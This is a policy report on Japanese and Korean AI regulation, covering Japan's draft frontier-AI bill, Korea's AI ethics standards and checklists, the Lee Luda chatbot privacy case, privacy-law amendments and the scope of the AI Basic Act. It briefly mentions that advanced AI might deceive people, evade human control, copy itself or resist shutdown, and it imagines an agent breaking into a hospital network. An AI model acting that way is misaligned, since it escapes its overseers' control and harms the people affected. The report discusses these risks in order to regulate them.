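The 18 November outline targets AI capable of playing a central role in causing serious harm, but it gives no number for the performance threshold. The group would consider exempting services whose design makes them low-risk, for example because they are specialized for one purpose. Specialization does not always mean low risk, since a tool built only for biology could be more useful to a terrorist than a general chatbot.

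The working group considered the training-compute thresholds in the EU and California, 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. At the first meeting, members expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall and wanted to measure capabilities as well. Measuring capabilities would track the danger more closely but would be harder for companies to apply. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, but it may discover a dangerous capability only after the model exists, and two competent testers may disagree about how dangerous that capability is.

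The government could solve this by telling companies when they are covered. Faisal reports that the government would designate "specified service providers" based on their number of users and the performance of their products, and that AISI would carry out technical assessments. This would give companies the certainty that members wanted, but it would also make AISI's competence crucial. The 18 November outline leaves open how far AISI's role would expand.

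### Foreign firms and open-weight models

Jiji reports that the drafters apparently had two foreign companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in mind. Under the 18 November outline, the rules should "naturally" cover a foreign service if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. The group reasoned that a Japanese law should deal with harm in Japan, and that a company needs to be able to recognize that it has duties there.

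Use in Japan is a sensible basis for jurisdiction but a rough measure of risk. Someone abroad could attack a Japanese power company using a model with hardly any Japanese customers, and the model's provider might fall outside the law even though the harm was in Japan.

Covering foreign developers is easier than enforcing the rules against them. Members warned that if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad, domestic firms would carry most of the burden. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sent representatives to the working group, so officials have contacts at those companies. A developer with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore an order much more easily. The published accounts of the outline describe no special mechanism for such a company, such as a duty to appoint a local representative or a power to block its service.

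The burden on Japanese firms also depends on the performance threshold. If the government sets it high enough to cover only the leading models, most domestic developers will have no new duties. A lower threshold will cover more of them and make unequal enforcement a serious competitive problem.

Many Japanese companies build products on somebody else's model. The working group thinks the upstream provider should normally take the safety measures, and it is cautious about giving the same duties to a company that incorporates AI already covered by the law. This approach makes sense when the provider controls the model and can update its safeguards.

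It works less well for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Members raised the case of an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify, which may leave no upstream provider to give orders to. Even a cooperative developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The government could place the duties on companies that host such a model as a service in Japan, but this would not reach people running it on their own computers. It is unclear from the published accounts which approach the bill would take.

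### What six companies told the group

On 11 November the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). It asked them about advanced risks, their safety work and the rules they thought necessary. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers submitted by Sakana AI and OpenAI. It published NTT's, but 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text and so does not report its contents.

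Anthropic was the most supportive of regulation. It called voluntary efforts insufficient and backed clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The binding measures it suggested included reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima process toward any legal reporting duty.

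Granting that last request would save paperwork. But the OECD does not verify Hiroshima reports, so they would be an adequate substitute only if Japanese officials could ask follow-up questions and punish false answers.

Google warned against a "rigid" approach and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It wanted any incident reporting to match existing rules for cyber incidents and to cover cases that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every business, regardless of its size or nationality and whether or not its models are open-weight.

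Google's last point is fair, since an attacker does not care who made the model. But limiting reports to actual harm would repeat a weakness that members had found in Article 16. If a model helped somebody try to release a pathogen, and the attempt failed only because of a laboratory mistake, officials would surely want to know. Ruling out duties before a model's release would also mean that the government could act only once a dangerous model was already in use.

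SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops language models, asked the government to request only the information it needs and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It also shared the members' worry about unequal enforcement and wanted rules that work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located.

The outline includes many of these requests. It calls for consistency with foreign rules, protection of confidential information, clear criteria and no duplicate reporting. Some of this is ordinary good drafting, and the overlap does not prove that any company influenced the text. But OpenAI is apparently one of the main companies the law is meant to bind, and the public cannot see what OpenAI asked for.

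### Still a proposal

As of early December 2026, the latest known step is the outline of 27 November. Jiji reports that the government aims to finalize the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but gives no date. Faisal expects submission during the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. The drafters may change the duties before submission, and the Diet can amend them afterward.

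## Korea's human-centered AI ethics standards and their checklists

Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, while Japan is still drafting its first penalties for AI companies. Korea also has a separate series of voluntary ethics texts. The best known were the human-centered AI ethics standards of December 2020, which officials, a standards body and some companies tried to make usable through checklists, a guidebook and a certificate. On 24 August 2026, the government issued their successor, the national AI ethics principles.

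The new principles have a basis in the AI Basic Act but aren't binding. In an annex, the government mentions AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself, but says the annex should not be read as adding duties.

### "Humanity" and ten requirements

Korea's first official AI-related ethics principles date from 2018. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, lists them as publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Policymakers' greater concern at the time was that early regulation would stifle innovation. In December 2019, a national AI strategy called for standards for trustworthy AI, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) began drafting them with a research group in April 2020.

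Accounts differ on how much time people had to comment. Park and colleagues write that the experts published a draft and then collected opinions for a year. In the news report *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*, Han writes that the ministry announced the draft on 27 November 2020 and the final text on 23 December, after public hearings. If Han's dates are right, the general public had less than four weeks. The year-long consultation may have taken place earlier, among people the experts chose to ask.

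The standards have "humanity" as their highest value and three principles under it:

- **Human dignity.** AI should not harm people's lives or their mental and physical health.
- **The public good of society.** Vulnerable groups should have access to AI, and it should improve human welfare in general.
- **The purposefulness of technology.** AI should be a tool that people need for their lives, and the process of developing it should be ethical too.

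The standards set ten requirements for every stage of AI development and use: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, non-infringement, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Non-infringement means that nobody should use AI for purposes that directly harm people.

Park and colleagues consider the ten-item list for developers fairly conventional. They think the unusual part was the government's stated aim of creating a self-regulatory environment while "avoiding constraints on both AI R&D and industrial growth".

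In May 2021, 120 civic organizations demanded laws to guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. The same month, the government published its strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021). The strategy's plan for putting the standards into practice consisted of education, a public forum and a checklist for researchers, developers and users to assess themselves. The OECD's register entry, *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, last updated in September 2022, records no evaluation of the standards.

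### From user control to a safe mode

The safety requirement is a good test of this plan because it started out fairly definite. In Han's summary, users should be able to control an AI system's operation if it makes errors or infringes on someone's rights. An outsider could check this by asking a user to stop the system and watching what happens.

Self-checking was the first step in putting the standards into practice. Cha reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that the June 2022 forum reviewed progress on a chatbot ethics checklist at Scatter Lab, which made the chatbot Lee Luda. A checklist for one product can be more precise than a general one, but a company that helps write its own checklist is unlikely to include questions it expects to fail.

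MSIT and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, then wrote a more technical guidebook for developers, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022). They considered existing principles too abstract for practical work and wanted a list concrete enough for developers to apply without working anything out themselves. They were thinking particularly of smaller companies, which rarely have the staff to invent their own tests. However, they also told readers to choose whatever suited their circumstances.

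The guidebook's introduction mentions 16 requirements and 59 check items, but the guidebook lists only 14 requirements, with 27 questions under them. The 59 may include more detailed checks from the part on verification, but that wouldn't explain the two missing requirements.

MSIT and TTA kept only four of the ten ethics requirements, the ones they thought they could treat as technical matters: diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. The item closest to the original idea of user control is requirement 11, a safe mode. It has two questions:

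1. Does the system apply a safe mode when a problem occurs, such as an attack, a drop in performance or a social controversy?
2. Does somebody receive a report when the system has a problem?

A developer answers each question in the guidebook with yes, no or not applicable. An engineer can build and test a safe mode, which makes it much more useful than a general instruction to be safe. But it no longer involves the user, since a safe mode can switch on automatically. A developer could answer yes to both questions even if the user had no way to stop the system.

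Accountability changed even more. In 2020 it meant settling who was responsible for what among designers, developers, service providers and users. None of the guidebook's 27 questions is about who is responsible. The closest ones cover analyzing risks, tracing the system's decisions and keeping a history of changes to the training data. These records would help an investigator work out what went wrong, but the companies involved could still blame one another.

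The guidebook tells developers to record where their data came from, which version they used and when it was compiled, and to publish a fact sheet describing the model. They should also analyze what could go wrong at each stage of the system's life and prepare a response to each risk. An auditor could ask for all of this evidence, but developers are not required to provide it.

None of the 27 questions concerns frontier risk. The security items cover attacks on the model, such as corrupting its training data or copying the model through its answers, but not whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. Very large models are mentioned mainly to relax a requirement. Because checking all of their training data for bias is impractical, the developer may check a sample. In fairness, the document describes the technology as of November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Its example of a fatal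 accident is from 2018, when an Uber test car detected a pedestrian but didn't stop.

### The TTA certificate

In December 2023, TTA and MSIT turned this work into a formal industry standard, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as Korea's first on AI trustworthiness (*국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정*, 2023). The standard draws on the 2020 ethics standards and six field-specific guidebooks, and covers an AI system from planning through release and monitoring.

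TTA also runs a voluntary scheme, Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), which is the first step where someone other than the developer judges the system. In July 2026 the telecom company KT announced a certificate for Mideum K 2.5 Pro, a 32-billion-parameter language model that it sells to businesses for tasks such as customer service. An earlier model in the series already had a certificate. Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'*, reports that no Korean company had previously obtained certificates for successive models in the same series.

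KT presented this as an achievement, and it is one. But it also suggests that developers rarely seek certification again when they release a new version, even though a certificate for the old model is little evidence about the new one.

Yun doesn't describe the documents KT supplied or the tests TTA ran, or say how many products have been certified. Yun writes much more about KT's performance on benchmarks, including a completion rate of about 87% on a test of carrying out tasks in connected systems. These results are useful to a buyer, but they don't show whether the model refuses dangerous requests or whether its users can stop it.

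Somewhat more is public about a certificate that TTA awarded to the Gyeonggi Province government in May 2026 for how it manages AI. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reports that TTA applied ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard for organizations that use AI. TTA assessed five areas: decision-making, data use, organizational culture and values, regulatory compliance, and risk management. The province's system makes the governor ultimately accountable. The certificate was Korea's first of its kind, but it went to a public body that uses AI, not to a company that develops it.

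### Too many guidelines

Meanwhile, other authorities issued guidance that developers could consult, including the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021), which mixes legal obligations with recommendations, and a guideline on AI in finance from the same year.

In 2024 an agency under the trade ministry added a checklist for developers, providers and users. The Korea Times' *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (2024) lists the qualities it covers, including transparency, privacy, convenience and being "solidarity-enhancing." The interior ministry followed with principles for the public sector, according to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025).

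MSIT released a draft of new national principles on 28 May 2026. DigitalToday reports that the ministry wanted an overall frame of reference because the relationship between the various guidelines had become unclear. A company selling a chatbot to a bank and a city government, for example, could reasonably have wondered which guidelines took precedence. The technology had also changed, and Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) mentions new concerns since 2020 about the surveillance of workers, plagiarism and the use of AI in hiring.

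The ministry worked on the text with KISDI, a government research institute. A nine-member committee discussed the direction and an eight-member working group wrote the draft. The public could comment online until 8 July, and the ministry collected 153 opinions in all. The process was more open than in 2020, at least in giving people more time to read the draft.

The text changed considerably between May and August. The May draft had six principles, none of them accountability. The August version had seven, including accountability. It also raised sustainability to one of the three values and replaced the value of trustworthiness of technology with a principle of reliability.

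### What the 2026 principles ask of developers

The final values are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles are human-centeredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. In the full text, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), the Korean government explains that it established them under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act and that other authorities should base their guidelines for particular fields on them. The same passage describes the principles as a voluntary norm that has no legal force and does not replace any statute.

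An annex assigns roles to suppliers, users and the state. "Supplier" covers everyone involved in planning, developing, providing or operating AI, so it combines the AI developers and AI deployers that the AI Basic Act treats separately. The government expects the companies involved to divide the work without leaving gaps.

| Subject | 2020 standards | What a supplier should do under the 2026 principles and annex |
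|---|---|---|
| Human control | Users can control the system if errors or infringements occur | Define the AI's tasks; provide ways for people to check, limit or stop it where necessary |
| Accountability | Clarify responsibilities among designers, developers, providers and users | Also record main decisions and changes, and give injured people a way to seek redress |
| Performance | No separate requirement | Set a minimum level and a way to measure it; keep checking during use |
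| Permissions | No separate requirement | Limit what the AI can access; detect and respond when it exceeds its limits |
| Harmful use | Do not use AI for purposes that directly harm people | Prepare for foreseeable misuse; check that people cannot easily get around safeguards |
| Training material | A general requirement on data management | Provide necessary information about the source and use of copyrighted works |

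The 2026 annex adds a provision on redress, calling on suppliers to set up a procedure through which victims can quickly request help. It doesn't specify how quickly or who decides if the supplier refuses. The Consumers Union of Korea had included relief for damage in a list of eight consumer rights it asked for in November 2020, but Han's account of the standards adopted a month later mentions only clarifying responsibility.

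The item on permissions matters most for AI agents. MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted to update the 2020 text for agents and physical AI. Korea's advice on stopping a system already covers developers, while Japan's equivalent is due in March 2027.

The seven principles use mostly mild verbs. Eight of their 20 statements, including the one on human intervention, use "endeavor". Only one uses "must", the strongest word in the document. Oddly, that statement is about setting a minimum level of performance and keeping to it, while the safety principle has no "must". None of the principles has legal force, so this may be an accident of drafting.

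The government also declined to rank the principles. When two of them conflict, the people involved should discuss the case and find a balance. For example, a developer might want to withhold details of a safety test because they would help an attacker, while customers want to see them. Both sides could cite the principles in support, but the developer would still control whether to release the details.

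Users have more responsibilities than before. They should review what an AI produces, avoid relying on it too much and not tamper with its safeguards. This is sensible advice, especially for companies that use AI to make decisions about other people. A supplier could also use it as an excuse after an accident, although the annex partly guards against this by including a check for suppliers on whether their designs encourage over-reliance.

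### Frontier risks in an annex

Part of the annex concerns frontier risk. Under the safety principle, the government warns that people could use AI to amplify advanced cyberattacks and biological dangers. It also warns that more autonomous systems might deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread themselves regardless of what anyone intended. Naver had dropped loss of control from its own safety framework seven weeks earlier.

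From the development stage onward, suppliers should check for misuse that could cause large-scale social harm. They should also prepare ways to prevent, limit or respond to dangers from the system's own operation, in proportion to how likely and serious those dangers are.

The advice does not cover how to test for deception, what result should delay a release or whom to tell about a bad result. The principles contain no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. The government writes at the start of the annex that readers must not interpret it as widening the principles or adding obligations. The safety principle in the main text mentions misuse, attacks and harm to society but none of the more specific dangers. Korea's binding safety duties for the largest models are in the AI Basic Act and its decree, and these principles do not change them.

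### "Things that we obviously need to do anyway"

Critics focused on the principles' lack of binding force. In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a center for AI and data policy at Gachon University, called the principles a declaration of values. "There are no sanctions for not following them," said Choi, who thought their effect would depend on more concrete codes for individual industries and services.

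An unnamed industry official told the same newspaper that the principles would have little practical effect because companies developing AI "obviously need to do" these things anyway. Some evidence supports this. Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, published an ethics charter for its algorithms in 2018, and SK Telecom later wrote a checklist for its products. But the claim is hard to test because companies don't have to show that they follow the principles.

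It also fits poorly with what Kakao said at a seminar on the final draft, ten days before the adoption. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the company, objected to the disclosure of training data. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026) reports Kim's concern that including it in the ethics principles could influence a debate that lawmakers had not yet settled. Evidently, the principles contained at least one item that not every company already followed. The objection is also decent evidence that voluntary principles can matter, since a company with nothing to fear from them would have had little reason to object. The final annex still includes a request for suppliers to provide information about copyrighted material.

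The ministry defended the principles as a common reference for developers, users, agencies and civil society. Kim Kyung-man, a senior MSIT official, told the seminar that the country needed standards everyone could agree on before it enacted laws. That is reasonable in general, but the AI Basic Act had already been in force for almost seven months, and it is the legal basis for the principles. A better defense is that the principles could reduce the confusion over competing guidelines. If other ministries rewrite their checklists to match, small developers will have less to read and fewer contradictions to resolve.

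Another MSIT official, Choi Woo-seok, said that there would be no need for additional regulation if people followed the principles properly. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the government would first need to know whether they were following the principles, which contain no reporting or inspection system to provide that evidence. Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament, said at the seminar that lawmakers would monitor how people applied the principles and support them through legislation.

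MSIT plans to publish explanations based on real cases, self-checklists for different sectors and teaching materials, though Money Today gives no dates for them. According to the annex, the self-checklist will contain more specific items. The ministry could use it to restore what the 2022 guidebook lost, for instance by asking when a user last stopped the system in a test and who was responsible for fixing the problems the test revealed.

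## Privacy law and the Lee Luda chatbot

In December 2020, the month Korea's government adopted its human-centered ethics standards, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released a chatbot called Lee Luda. It had the persona of a 20-year-old college student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that it also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab suspended the service within weeks and later scrapped the model.

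The ethics standards called for respect for diversity as well as privacy, but they had no legal force. Under Korea's legally binding Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the state could punish Scatter Lab for using people's private messages, but not for the chatbot's insults.

### Real messages as replies

The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of the second app submitted excerpts from their KakaoTalk conversations and received dating advice.

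Scatter Lab trained a language model on about 9.4 billion messages from these conversations, written by some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which the chatbot chose its replies. A user who asked Luda where she lived could therefore receive a sentence that a real woman had sent to her boyfriend.

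Scatter Lab's claim to have permission was weak. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, explains that the apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the uses of personal data, and that the company treated logging in as consent. The other people in the conversations may never have used either app. Still, during the January 2021 inspection the company maintained that "there is no legal issue" with the consent, according to The Asia Business Daily.

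### The 2021 decision

Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It found eight violations of PIPA. The main findings were about consent, weak anonymization and a careless release of code:

- **Consent.** Users could not have guessed from the words "new service development" that a chatbot would repeat their messages to strangers. Scatter Lab had therefore used the data beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.
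- **Research.** Since 2020, PIPA had let companies use pseudonymized data (data with identifying details removed or replaced) for scientific research without consent. The commission rejected this defense. As Park and colleagues explain, the company had not made enough effort to pseudonymize the messages, and sending people's sentences to chatbot users was not research.
- **Published code.** From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab shared AI models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's genders and relationships.

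The investigation also covered data on more than 200,000 children under 14, which the company had collected without parental consent. The company's services did not check users' ages.

The commission fined Scatter Lab 47.8 million won and added a surcharge of 55.5 million won, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The total of 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, is roughly 15 US cents for each user whose messages went into the training data. The commission also issued corrective orders. Its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that companies could not indiscriminately use data collected for one service in another without clearly informing people and getting their explicit consent.

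Park, a lawyer at Shin & Kim, objects that it is nearly impossible to find every personal detail in free text, and that companies cannot tell how much pseudonymization is enough. Park would excuse a company that misses some details without intent or gross negligence. That exception seems fair to a company that has made a serious attempt, but it would not have helped Scatter Lab much, since the commission found that the company had not removed even names and phone numbers before training the model.

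### Why the insults went unpunished

PIPA shares some language with the ethics standards. Its stated purpose includes realizing the "dignity and value of the individuals", in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020). But the law covers only personal information, which it defines as information relating to a living individual. A slur against a minority usually contains no such information, so the commission had no basis for punishing it.

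The chatbot's insults helped cause the scandal that led to the investigation, but they did not increase the penalty. People's control over their own data was the only part of "human-centered" AI that had legal force in this case.

Lee Luda's privacy problems and offensive replies were partly related. A chatbot that repeats real messages will repeat any prejudice in them, so stricter control of the data might have prevented some of the offensive replies. But a company could get valid consent for every message and still build an abusive chatbot.

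In January 2021, civic groups urged the commission to punish Scatter Lab and argued that compliance with ethics "should not rely on goodwill", according to The Asia Business Daily. They wanted clear legal rules for AI. Korea passed its AI Basic Act almost four years later.

### The relaunch and the lawsuit

Scatter Lab relaunched the chatbot in October 2022 as Lee Luda 2.0. The new version generated its replies word by word instead of retrieving whole sentences from a database. This made it much less likely to repeat somebody's message in full, although generative models can also reproduce parts of their training data.

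The company had meanwhile published ethics principles and added an abuse-detection model and a penalty system. In beta tests, 99.78% of the chatbot's output was reportedly non-toxic on average. If that figure refers to individual replies, a million of them would include about 2,200 toxic ones. These measures addressed the harm that the commission could not punish, but Scatter Lab took them under pressure from the public and its customers, and a company with a less famous chatbot might not have done the same.

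Some users had also sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymized and that training the model counted as scientific research. Park and colleagues had thought that the generative version would be more likely to qualify as research. The ruling concerns the original data, but it should make developers cautious about relying on the research argument.

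The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won, as Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. At the top rate, payments to 259 people would exceed the 2021 penalty. Scatter Lab has appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If the ruling stands, private lawsuits could become a bigger financial threat to developers than the 2021 penalty was, though users waited more than four years for a first judgment.

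### Alipay and DeepSeek

The commission has since used the same law against much larger companies, penalizing Kakao Pay, Apple and the payment company Alipay in January 2025 over transfers of personal data abroad. Kakao Pay's penalty was 5.97 billion won (PIPC, 2025), almost 58 times Scatter Lab's. The commission also ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model it had built with data used without consent, and losing a model could cost an AI developer far more than a fine.

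A month later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea on the commission's recommendation. In April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek had also used prompts for training without at first letting users opt out. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts destroyed and establish a lawful basis for sending data abroad. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, added an opt-out and restored downloads at the end of the month.

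The commission got a foreign developer to change its product in about ten weeks, even though PIPA, unlike the AI Basic Act, has no explicit clause on conduct abroad, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) notes. The suspension was limited, since people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could still download and run DeepSeek's models. The investigation examined the handling of users' data and did not test whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

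### Higher fines and easier training

In 2026 Korea raised its penalties for privacy violations but loosened its rules on AI training. The National Assembly passed the first amendment in February, and it took effect on 11 September. It allows penalties of up to 10% of revenue for repeated or serious violations, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*. The trade newsletter CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026) lists three triggers for the 10% tier: repeat serious violations within three years, a single incident affecting at least 10 million people, or blatant disregard of an earlier corrective order. The existing 3% limit still applies to other violations. A first offense involving 600,000 people, like Scatter Lab's, would therefore not reach the higher tier.

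The amendment also makes chief executives ultimately responsible for data protection. *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화* (방, 2026) reports that the amendment strengthens the authority of the estimated 700 to 800 privacy officers whom the law requires companies and institutions to appoint.

The second amendment passed on 20 August and takes effect on 9 March 2027. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) describes it as a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest. Developers had complained that pseudonymized video, images and speech were often too degraded to train a good model. Until now, their main way around this was a regulatory sandbox, which exempted selected projects for two years, or four at most.

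The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) describes how the new exception works, based on the version that cleared committee in May. A developer may reuse personal data that it has already collected lawfully, without asking people again, if it meets three conditions:

1. Anonymized or pseudonymized data would not be good enough to develop the AI.
2. The developer has put the required safeguards in place.
3. The project serves the public interest, or it protects people's interests or benefits society with a very low risk of unfairly harming anyone.

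The commission must also approve the project in advance. For sensitive data, it first requires a risk assessment and publishes a summary of the results. After approval, it periodically checks that the developer is following the terms, and it must restrict the processing if the developer obtained approval dishonestly or no longer meets the conditions. The newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that a draft decree of 23 November 2026 would also require developers to name a person responsible for the data and to destroy the data once they no longer need it.

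Shin & Kim calls this a de facto permit system. Privacy specialist Min points out in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that the permit would cover original, non-pseudonymized data without the consent of the people concerned. Their protection will therefore depend heavily on how strictly the commission interprets "public interest" and "social benefit", which can be read broadly. However, an official will examine each project before training starts, which no Korean official did for Lee Luda.

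I doubt the exception would have protected Scatter Lab. The company would have had trouble showing that it had collected the messages lawfully, or that a companion chatbot with access to people's private conversations posed a very low risk. The exception covers developing AI and improving its performance, and it would be hard to argue that this includes showing people's messages to other users.

### Japan's privacy law and training data

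Japan's privacy regulator took a milder approach to OpenAI. In June 2023 it issued a notice about ChatGPT under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, warning OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories or criminal records, without consent. The regulator told OpenAI to try to keep such data out of what it gathered for training, remove any that got through as soon as possible, and respect requests from individuals or the regulator not to collect from particular sites. It also told OpenAI to explain in Japanese how it used personal data. The regulator had not found a specific violation and imposed no penalty, but it reserved the right to take further action.

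The latest reform relaxes some of that notice's requirements. The Diet passed it on 10 July 2026, and it was promulgated a week later. It is meant to make data easier to use, particularly for statistical analysis and AI development, and to strengthen enforcement, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information Promulgated*. It applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services.

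Hidaka (2026), writing on the blog of the Japanese company MenuMenu, compares Japan's new "statistics exception" with Korea's. Japan's exception covers passing personal data to another company and collecting sensitive data that is already public. A developer using it must publish certain information and sign a written agreement with any supplier of the data. Hidaka finds no requirement for the regulator to review the use in advance. The exception will take effect within two years of promulgation, on a date the government has not yet set.

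The Japanese route is quicker and more predictable for companies because they can plan a project without waiting for a commission to vote. But a regulator that doesn't review projects in advance may learn about a bad one only after the developer has trained the model, when it is difficult to remove one person's data.

### Little reach over frontier risk

Korea's privacy regulator can demand documents, fine a company and order it to destroy a model. These powers would also be useful for inspecting AI safety, but the regulator can use them only where personal information is involved.

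A model could learn from scientific papers how to help make a biological weapon, or from software manuals and public code how to help with a cyberattack. A developer could remove every personal detail from this material, comply with privacy law, and still have a dangerous model. Loss of control has even less to do with consent, because a system can resist shutdown whether or not its developer had permission to use the training data.

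The law applies when an accident involving frontier AI exposes personal data. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and copied its patient records, the commission could investigate. But it would first question the hospital, which held the records and had a duty to protect them. Whether the developer had tested the agent for such behavior would fall largely under other laws.

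## Who Korea's AI Basic Act covers, what it makes them disclose and how it is enforced

The most important of those other laws is the AI Basic Act. Its stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Competitiveness gets the most space, as 17 of the 46 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute are about supporting the AI industry. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, set out what companies must do about the AI they supply.

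The Act's duties apply to generative, high-impact and high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A company that sells software for forecasting a warehouse's stock has little to do under the Act beyond checking that its product isn't high-impact. The transparency duties apply to far more companies than the other duties do, because they cover generative AI of any size and for almost any purpose.

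### Four layers of rules

The Act and the Enforcement Decree are both binding. The decree sets details the Act leaves open, such as revenue thresholds and acceptable kinds of label.

The science ministry, MSIT, issues notices, which rank below the decree. How binding a notice is depends on the article of the Act that authorizes it. The minister determines how companies must carry out their safety duties for high-performance AI, but can only recommend that companies follow the notice's details for high-impact AI.

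Five sets of ministry guidelines form the lowest tier. They cover transparency, safety, identifying high-impact AI, the duties that come with it, and impact assessment. They explain how the ministry interprets the law but don't bind the courts. Companies still rely heavily on the guidelines because they contain most of the worked examples.

The ministry also narrowed the Act through rules and guidelines. Sangchul Park (2026) criticizes this in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, writing that officials did it to avoid amending the statute. Park is close to the process, as a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential committee on AI strategy. A company that follows the guidelines is unlikely to have trouble with the ministry, but a court could still read the Act differently.

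### Developers, deployers and everybody else

The Act imposes duties on AI developers and on the AI deployers that build on their work. Shin & Kim cites Naver's HyperCLOVA and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples of what developers supply, and Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company that offers a writing service, as a deployer. A company can be both, and public bodies can also qualify as either.

The Act imposes no duties on "users", the people and companies that receive an AI product or service. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is a user, even if the videos earn money. So is a film studio that pays another company to make an actor look younger with AI. In that case, the Act covers the company that developed the technology and the company that sells the service to the studio, but not the studio, the streaming platform or the audience.

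The Korean ministry reads the term "deployer" more narrowly than the EU's AI Act, which uses it for an organization that uses an AI system in its work. Park gives the example of a hiring tool that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to choose among job applicants. Under the ministry's guidelines, the first company is both a developer and a deployer, the second is a deployer, and the third is only a user.

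This reading spares thousands of ordinary businesses from regulation, as the ministry intended, but it means the Act mostly protects the employer, as the user of the tool, rather than the applicant the tool rejects. The Act calls people like the applicant "affected persons", but the only article that clearly protects them is the one on impact assessments, which companies need only "endeavor" to carry out. Park thinks the more natural reading of the statute would make the employer a deployer, and the strategy committee has told the ministry to amend the Act to protect affected persons.

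The Act also excludes AI for national defense and security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes. A developer that sells a chatbot to the public and a targeting system to the army therefore has duties under the Act only for the chatbot.

### Foreign companies and their representatives

The Act applies to activities abroad if they affect the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company with no address or office in the country must also appoint a domestic representative if any one of these is true:

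- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order under the Act.

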